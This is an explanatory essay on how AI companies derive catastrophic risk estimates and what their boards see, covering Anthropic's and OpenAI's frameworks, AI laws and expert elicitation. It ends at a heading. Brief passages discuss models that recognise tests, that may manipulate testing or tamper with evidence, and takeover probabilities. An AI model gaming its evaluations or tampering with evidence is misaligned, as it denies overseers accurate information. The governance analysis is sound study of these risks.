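# What the board of a frontier AI company should be told about how catastrophic risk estimates are derived

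## Boards, management and catastrophic risk estimates

A catastrophic risk estimate is a statement of how likely a catastrophe is, or how large it would be. The companies that build the most capable AI models now produce such estimates about their own systems, and their boards of directors receive them. Definitions of catastrophe vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This document is the company's safety framework, meaning its published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

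A corporation's board chooses the chief executive, oversees the leadership and can replace it. The executives hire and manage everyone else. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. In describing its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that these arrangements all push directors toward the stockholders' financial interests. Most directors work part-time, and many sit on several boards. They have a legal duty to oversee the company's serious risks, but they don't run tests themselves, and most of what they know about a model comes from papers that management wrote.

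Directors of other companies also depend on management in this way, but they usually have some means of checking what they are told. An airline's directors can compare a safety briefing with a count of accidents and near misses. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic describes, and that absence provides very little information about the risk. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance if the annual risk is 1% and a 90% chance if it is 10%, so one such year shifts the odds between the two estimates by a factor of only 1.1. Three such years are compatible, at the conventional 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of up to 63%. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe at a constant level of risk, but these companies replace their best models every few months.

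There is no record to check a catastrophic risk estimate against, so the estimate is only as good as its derivation. The people who understand that derivation best work for the executives whose launch plans depend on the answer. Even if researchers believe in their tests and executives summarise them in good faith, the board can end up with a phrase it has no way to examine. Directors can then only accept the estimate or distrust the people who made it, and neither amounts to oversight. To oversee the estimate, they need to know enough about its derivation to disagree with the number on its merits. For example, a director might accept every test result and still think the risk is higher than management does, because two of management's arguments rest on the same doubtful premise.

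Some AI companies have changed whom their directors answer to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law permits its directors to balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a growing share of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and the foundation's board governs safety practices at the for-profit company, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), though the OpenAI Foundation lists Bret Taylor as chair of both boards. These structures affect which goals directors can pursue, but they don't change where directors get their information.

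### Probabilities, ratings and thresholds

Estimates come in three forms, the simplest of which is a probability. Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year compounds to about 11.5% over three years, so the 15% implies that Christiano expected the risk to rise to roughly 6% in each of the two later years, a claim that others can dispute. Christiano also warned that the numbers express subjective belief, with no model behind them that yields "precise or stable estimates". By November, Christiano was describing an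 AI takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Risk ratings expressed in words are coarse, so a risk can rise without its rating changing. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system with access to sensitive assets might act against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had already reported a rise in the risk while keeping the words "very low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and in April 2026 Anthropic called it "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an assessment of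 its model Mythos Preview.

According to a story on the investor site Webull, Anthropic said of the August change that its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but that it chose the more conservative word because it was less certain. That one word reflected both the level of risk and the company's confidence in that level, and readers can't separate the two from the word alone.

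The remaining form is a finding that a model has not crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company thinks stronger protections are necessary. Anthropic's policy has such a threshold for automated research and development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. In August 2026 Anthropic found that its models had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than in earlier reports. A company can also find that a model has crossed a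 threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to pose "critical" cybersecurity risk.

A threshold finding is about what a model can do. It doesn't give the probability of harm or show how close the model is to the threshold, since a model just below it and a model far below it get the same result. No formula converts one form of estimate into another. Unless the company attaches numerical ranges to its words, one director may take "low" to mean one in a thousand while another takes it to mean one in twenty, and both can approve the same minutes without noticing that they disagree.

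### From evidence to board summary

Anthropic's policy outlines how a risk estimate is made. Staff choose threat models, gather evidence on each, judge what the evidence shows, account for safeguards and state the remaining risk. The company puts the result in a periodic Risk Report, which it shares with its board and publishes with redactions. Information can be lost at any stage, from the choice of threat models to the writing of the report.

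A threat model is a described route by which an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group make a biological weapon. A route that nobody writes down gets no estimate, so it counts as zero in the total. Companies do not all write down the same routes, so two boards told that their company has assessed "catastrophic risk" could be hearing about different lists. Anthropic's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it has no row for cyberattacks, the category in which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical".

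Evidence about a model comes largely from tests, which may show less than the model can do. Capability elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training. A team can report that a model failed after an afternoon of elicitation or a month of it. Test results can also be affected by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Anthropic concedes in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also warns that, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts will have to consider whether those systems have tampered with the key evidence. Summaries usually give the score, but a director would need to know the effort and test conditions behind it to have grounds for doubting it.

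Expert elicitation, a procedure for obtaining probabilities, with their uncertainty, from people, is easily confused with capability elicitation, which is done on models. Expert estimates can be too high or too low, depending on which experts are chosen and how the questions are worded. Errors from weak capability elicitation mostly make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. If a board paper does not say whether "elicitation" refers to people or models, directors cannot tell which way the figure is likely to be wrong.

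Somebody then has to judge what the evidence adds up to, and most of the argument is in this step. The misalignment rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two using the term "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

Four modest arguments can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. For example, if two arguments each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five (an invented figure) and have nothing in common, together they cut the odds by a factor of 25. If both fail whenever the model can recognise a test, the second adds very little to the first. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and several arguments could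 share the premise that it is not. A premise whose failure would change the rating is a key assumption. Another of the eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and a director who sees only the word "low" would not know that the rating depends on it.

An external reviewer that examines a company's evidence and reasoning about risk can catch a weak step of this sort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so with Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which the company rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," the reviewers wrote in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR was disputing how Anthropic reached its conclusion, which could still be correct, and it could do so only because it had seen the argument.

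Reviewers, like the board, can depend on the company for their information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's own August report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

Residual risk is the risk left after counting safeguards, on the assumption that they work and are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A statement that filters are in place can therefore be true of a public product without covering traffic like this. Small gaps in coverage matter more than they seem to. If a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but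 5% of such requests never pass through it, about 6% get through overall, nearly six times the 1% suggested by the filter's test result. These percentages are made up, but the effect holds whenever a filter is good and its coverage is incomplete. A summary can easily include the test result and leave out the list of exemptions.

The last stage is the summary. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report before it goes to the board with the internal feedback. The August report is 186 pages long. A part-time director will probably rely on a few of those pages, and whoever chooses them decides whether the director learns about the dissent, the range of views and the assumptions, or only about the rating.

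### Absolute and marginal risk

A director who follows all of this can still be wrong about whether an estimate measures absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a company's system poses. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's model would create a 3% chance of catastrophe if it were the only one available. Rival models offer an attacker nearly the same help, so withdrawing the company's model would lower the overall chance only from 10% to 9.5%. The absolute risk is then 3% and the marginal risk is half a percentage point, and management could truthfully report either figure to the board.

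Anthropic's policy gives a serious argument for looking at the marginal figure, which is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. But every company can reason this way at once. If five companies have interchangeable models, each board can be told, correctly, that its own company's marginal contribution is close to zero, and all five can approve, leaving the 10% unchanged.

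Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is limited, and if the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board must explicitly approve the Risk Report. But the marginal figure also depends on a forecast of what competitors have and what they will do. Management supplies that forecast too, and tests of the company's own model cannot check it.

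## What company policies and AI laws require a board to see

The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI give the board no defined role in assessing a model's risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it, and the directors receive the papers afterwards. OpenAI's executives also make the decision, but a committee of directors can overrule them. The European Union and California now require companies to publish or file a good deal of information about catastrophic risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. All three sets of rules contain very little about what directors must see.

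### How Anthropic's board receives a Risk Report

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Company experts assess the risks and write a draft. They collect criticism from colleagues, especially about weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and they usually ask trusted outsiders as well. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. After approving the report, they "promptly" share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback.

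If the attached criticism shows that several researchers doubted an argument, a director can ask management how it answered them. But outside feedback goes only to the two executives, and the policy doesn't list it among the papers they must pass on to the board. The policy also doesn't require anyone to record why a criticism didn't change the rating.

Each report must cover every stage from threat models to residual risk, including the criteria for choosing the threat models. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks and disclose where the company's practice departed from what the previous report described. Directors should therefore see the reasoning, but they may not learn how uncertain the conclusions are, because the policy does not require a probability, a range or a definition of "low".

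Anthropic also doesn't issue a Risk Report with each new model, and a report has to cover only the models in use on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If reports came six months apart, a model released the day after one report's coverage date could go about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. However, the policy applies the procedure that ends with the board only to Risk Reports, not to these separate analyses.

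The directors have to vote on a Risk Report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, and the Trust must then approve the report too. Management relies on marginal risk when it thinks the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high. If it concludes that the absolute risk is low, it can go ahead without a vote. So if management wrongly rates the absolute risk as low, the directors lose a vote in which they might have caught the mistake.

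The wording also leaves room for judgement. When industry-wide risk is high, the report must analyse competitors if the argument for going ahead rests even "partly" on marginal risk, but the vote is required only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in that argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two people whose approval is enough when no vote is required.

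Anthropic also updates the board every quarter on staff reports of suspected policy violations, including reports it could not substantiate. Staff can make these reports anonymously. The company must notify the board promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. At least one recipient of complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be a director. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of these rules, with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The system is designed to catch violations, so a researcher who thinks the company followed every step but still rated a risk too low has no violation to report.

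The board must also approve changes to the policy itself, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so directors have had regular chances to consider how the company assesses risk, though not necessarily the individual assessments.

Earlier versions of the policy involved the board and the Trust sooner. Until October 2024, the policy had the board approve evaluations in advance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the two executives had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to proceed before acting on it.

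### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust receives the same papers as the board and has more control over who checks them. Its trustees hold no equity in the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. It must also approve the choice of reviewer, while Anthropic only has to consult the board on that choice.

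Without such a request, the policy requires an external review only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the report is so heavily redacted that public readers could not judge its conclusions. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can declare a report significantly redacted. But that declaration forces a review only after Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses the threshold, and in August 2026 it concluded that none did.

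In a full review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so directors may well discuss the report before they can read the review. Anthropic is trying to have the review done before the board's discussion and may later require that order. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests and no financial interest in the company, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. Under the policy, reviewers address questions close to those a director would want answered: whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, and where they disagree with it.

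The Trust will also elect a majority of the board's directors and can remove them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October for its planned public offering. A company owned by the founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to choose the other directors.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointments partly support that description. Bernanke is an economist, and the newest trustee is an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). People with these backgrounds can recognise a bad inference, but they may need a specialist to tell them that a test was weak, so they have good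 reason to use their power to request a review.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development. Staff write up what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews these reports. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

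OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power than Anthropic's board has under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It can demand reports from management, and OpenAI's framework expressly allows the board to reverse a decision. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it. Anthropic's directors could also stop a release, using the general authority any board has over its executives, but no step in the policy prompts them to consider it.

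OpenAI's committee has less assurance about what it will be shown, because the framework promises it visibility into the process but does not list the documents it must receive. If the advisory group splits or leadership rejects its advice, the framework does not require the committee's briefing to include the losing argument. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards, on conditions that include disclosing this publicly. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework does not require a board vote when this kind of argument plays a major role in the decision.

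This framework may not last much longer, because OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited, as evidence of growing risk, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face during a model evaluation and early signs that the Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so the executives who decide which safeguards are sufficient are also deciding on a large expense.

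It is also disputed who assesses risk at OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that these four companies published in 2025 leave the decision with management. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepare a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) when a model reaches a critical capability level. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gives the final decision on its highest-risk models to executive officers or their delegates.

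The xAI framework relies more on numerical thresholds. One requires a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This threshold is precise, but nobody knows how it relates to the probability of a catastrophe. A director told only that the model had passed would not know that it might have lied in 49% of the cases.

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the other companies' 2025 documents.

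| Company | Who drafts | Who approves | When the board sees it | Dissent attached? | Must method and uncertainty appear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Promptly after approval | Yes, internal feedback | Reasoning yes, uncertainty no |
| OpenAI | Staff, for the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Briefings on major releases; committee can demand more | No rule | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards; no set form for uncertainty |
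| Google DeepMind | Staff | Internal governance body | No set step | No rule | Safety case; no set form for uncertainty |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers | Leadership team | No set step | No rule | Assessment of residual risk; no set form for uncertainty |
| Microsoft | Staff | Executive officers or delegates | No set step | No rule | Written risk assessment; no set form for uncertainty |
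| xAI | Staff who "own" each risk | No named approver | No set step | No rule | Test pass marks; no set form for uncertainty |

Boards may see more in practice than company policies and AI laws require. But a director has a weaker claim to a document that the company shares only by custom, especially when a launch is days away.

### European, Californian and New York rules

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign. METR (2025) turned the chapter into a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, with separate stages for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them.

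Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from these models. The estimate can be a number or a verbal score such as "moderate". The Code has stricter requirements for the company's argument that the risk is acceptable. Before a model goes on the market, the company normally has to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report containing that argument. The report must describe the safety margins, the assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

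The Code has companies assign responsibility for oversight at board level, for example to a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. It doesn't require those directors to receive or approve the Model Report. A regulator in Brussels can therefore be entitled to a fuller account of a model's risks than the company's own directors. A board could easily fix this by asking for the report.

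California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. According to Anthropic's summary, one key requirement is that developers publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Large developers' frameworks must cover their thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. When large developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe a method of estimating risk. It does not require outside assessment either, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

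One provision of SB 53 does concern directors. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees who work on these risks, and must share the disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This sharing requirement excludes any officer or director whom a disclosure accuses of wrongdoing. The channel covers specific and substantial dangers as well as breaches of the law, so some researchers can use it to raise concerns with the board even if they have no violation of company policy to report.

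SB 53 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy define catastrophic risk differently. The law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, if it happens in one of several listed ways. Anthropic's policy uses the term only for much larger harms, and the company handles the legal definition in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic, that framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy's thresholds do not. A director who is correctly told that catastrophic risk is low under one document therefore still doesn't know whether it is low under the other.

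OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as its Californian framework and as the public summary of its European one, but the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how the company manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It has no equivalent of California's quarterly disclosures to directors, and neither law requires an outside audit. Penalties in both states are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at the third-quarter rate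 of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reported.

Ordinary corporate law requires directors of Delaware companies, including Anthropic, to make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning about the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors can generally meet this low standard by having a reporting system and responding to warnings, and courts rarely examine whether the reports contained good estimates.

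### A report that arrives after approval

Directors who receive a Risk Report after management has approved it keep all their legal authority. They can order more tests, tell management to withdraw a model, or replace the chief executive.

Requiring the board's approval before a release may not change the number of votes needed to stop it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026. Four belonged to the Trust's appointees, one of these was vacant, and the chief executive could break ties. With six directors voting, it would have taken four votes either to halt a release or to refuse approval beforehand, because the chief executive would decide a three-three split in both cases. The Trust's separate vote is a stronger check when marginal risk is at issue, since the Trust can refuse approval whatever the board does.

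Requiring the board's approval changes who has to act. Management must bring its argument to a meeting, and directors must take a position on it. If the board only receives the report for information, a director has to object, find allies and propose a motion, possibly against a product that customers already use. If one model earned a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue (an invented share), withdrawing it would cost about $46 million a day. A director with moderate doubts about an argument might well ask for another month of testing before the launch, but would need to be much surer to ask for a withdrawal.

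A late report is still useful for the next decision. Ratings often rest on the same arguments from one report to the next, so a board that finds a weak premise in February can tell management not to rely on it in August. This only works if directors record the objection and check whether the next report addresses it, and Anthropic's policy has no step for either.

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3 of its policy as a way to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". It said it stopped asking the board to approve evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests change too often for that to be practical. It also found that assessing models every three months led teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. It says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for external review yet, so it is treating the practice as an experiment.

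A further reason is that Anthropic had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when crossing it obliged the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recounted this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments.

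These are decent reasons for flexible tests and commitments, but not for giving the board the report after it has been approved, since directors could vote on a report whatever tests it used. A better defence is that executives understand the evidence and should be responsible for the decision. Part-time directors who had to approve every long technical report might approve most of them with little scrutiny, and would then be less inclined to criticise the arguments they had approved.

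Williams and Freund's proposal would avoid much of this problem by requiring board sign-off only before a company deploys models above a certain capability level. They thought this would be a relatively small burden and would "meaningfully increase accountability". With only a few votes a year, directors would have time to read the argument and the dissent before each one. The capability level would have to be easy to verify, however, because if management decides when a model has reached it, management also decides when the board gets a vote. Williams and Freund also criticized Anthropic for largely assessing itself. The Trust's power to request reviews, added about a month later, partly addresses that criticism.

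## Probabilities drawn from expert judgement

None of the six companies' policies specifies how to state uncertainty, so a director who wants a probability of catastrophe has to ask someone for one, and the answer will rest on that person's judgement. These answers are easy to misread because a small change in the question can change the estimate as much as new evidence does. Christiano, the OpenAI director, is a useful case because he gave six estimates in about ten weeks in autumn 2026.

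### One director's numbers

Christiano put the first two figures in a footnote to his September statement on joining the board. In November he gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on them. He then spoke as a private citizen in a podcast interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026).

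| Month | Event | Period | Condition | Figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | None | 4% | Christiano |
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 3 years | None | 15% | Christiano |
| November | AI takeover | 3 years | Fastest possible development | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| November | Misaligned AI ends normal life for you, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | None | About 20% | Wilkins |
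| November | AI takeover | 1 year | None | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Patel |
| November | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% | Patel |

The fairest comparison over time is between September's 4% and the unconditional phrase from the podcast. Both cover one year and describe similar events. Christiano described a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and calling the shots on Earth, with humans unable to stop them. He could have used the November phrase in September without changing his mind, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios (the midpoint is 3.2%). Constantin's headline, however, rendered the phrase as "about 10%", which would be 2.5 times the September figure.

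He probably did raise his estimate somewhat. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that he told the Toronto audience the field's trajectory had been "extremely alarming over the last three to six months". However, between one and four of those months had already passed when he wrote the September statement. Constantin reported that he also pointed to a METR finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The mathematical results are evidence about how soon superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) might arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether developers could control it.

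New evidence can't explain the rise from 10% to 20%, because those figures appeared about a week apart. The 20% covers a wider event, which includes collateral damage even if AI never takes over. If the November phrase means 10%, new evidence accounts for at most a 2.5-fold rise since September, and the wider event accounts for a further doubling. If the phrase means 5%, the wider event accounts for nearly all of the difference between 4% and 20%. Some of the difference may be noise, since Christiano claimed no precision for his figures.

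The coin flip is conditional on developers going as fast as possible. If Christiano had already held that view in September, his 15% for the same three years would have implied at most a 30% chance that they would do so, and less if slower paths carried any risk. People often drop conditions and time periods when they repeat a number. Wilkins' opening sentence applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", whereas Wells reported three years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 50% with no period. Staff who summarise an estimate for directors can easily leave out the same details.

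Christiano's interview is more useful to a board than his headline figures because it includes some of the component estimates. He saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and Patel reported that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping it under control. One third times one half is about 17%, which fits "significantly more than 10%". This calculation is a reconstruction, but it lets a director disagree with a specific estimate. For example, a director who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at only 5% would get 2.5% from the same calculation.

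Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Spread evenly, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, so his minimum for extinction is a quarter of Christiano's September figure for loss of control. Both could be right, because extinction is a different and worse event.

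GDN Online reported that Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not spell out how extinction would happen. Hubinger was mainly worried about future models, so the 10% does not contradict Anthropic's own "low" rating from August, which covers models the company has already built. Anthropic's directors might think it does if they were told only the 10%.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when a company's alignment lead says "10%", people take it as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement, but a weaker reason to withhold it. A board that allows a release is already acting as if the risk is low enough, and a stated figure gives directors something to question. Analysts can partly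 make up for the missing record by testing experts on questions whose answers can be checked.

### Structured elicitation and its record

Structured procedures are designed to keep the most senior or most talkative person from deciding a group's answer. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats, usually for two or three rounds.

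The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi with an open discussion in the middle. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The best estimate comes last because people who start with it tend to set their range too close to it.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the experts talk through their evidence and what they took the question to mean. Nobody has to agree.
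3. Estimate: each expert privately answers again.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second answers with a formula, often a simple average.

Roger Cooke's classical model gives experts different weights based on their answers to ten or more test questions from their own field, whose correct answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Over 20 questions, the true answer should fall below the lowest value once, above the highest value once, and in each of the two ranges between them nine times.

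The analyst then scores each expert by how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. An overconfident expert whose ranges miss the truth eight times in 20, four times on each side, scores about 0.006. The analyst multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the result to weight the expert's answers to the real questions. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

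These procedures have a fairly good record on ordinary questions. In a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 by having 76 people forecast 14 outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion and revision improved them further.

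The evidence on Cooke's method is more mixed. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies, computing weights from some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. Compared with equal weights, Cooke's weights made the panels' answers roughly twice as informative, mainly by narrowing their ranges, but made calibration somewhat worse. On a measure that combines the two, Cooke's weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. A director whose main worry is overconfidence therefore has no strong reason to prefer them to equal weights.

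All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers analysts could check. If experts give an event a 1 in 1,000 chance, an analyst needs about a thousand such forecasts to expect even one event to occur. Discussion may also do less to settle disputes about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely narrowed the gap.

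A company can still test the people whose estimates it relies on. It could ask them for a range for its next model's score on a dangerous-capability test, or for the number of security incidents it will record next quarter. If the actual results keep falling outside their ranges, directors should widen the ranges on everything else those people estimate. Accurate forecasts are weaker evidence that their catastrophe estimates are reliable, since someone can forecast test scores well and know very little about catastrophes.

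### Averaging experts who disagree

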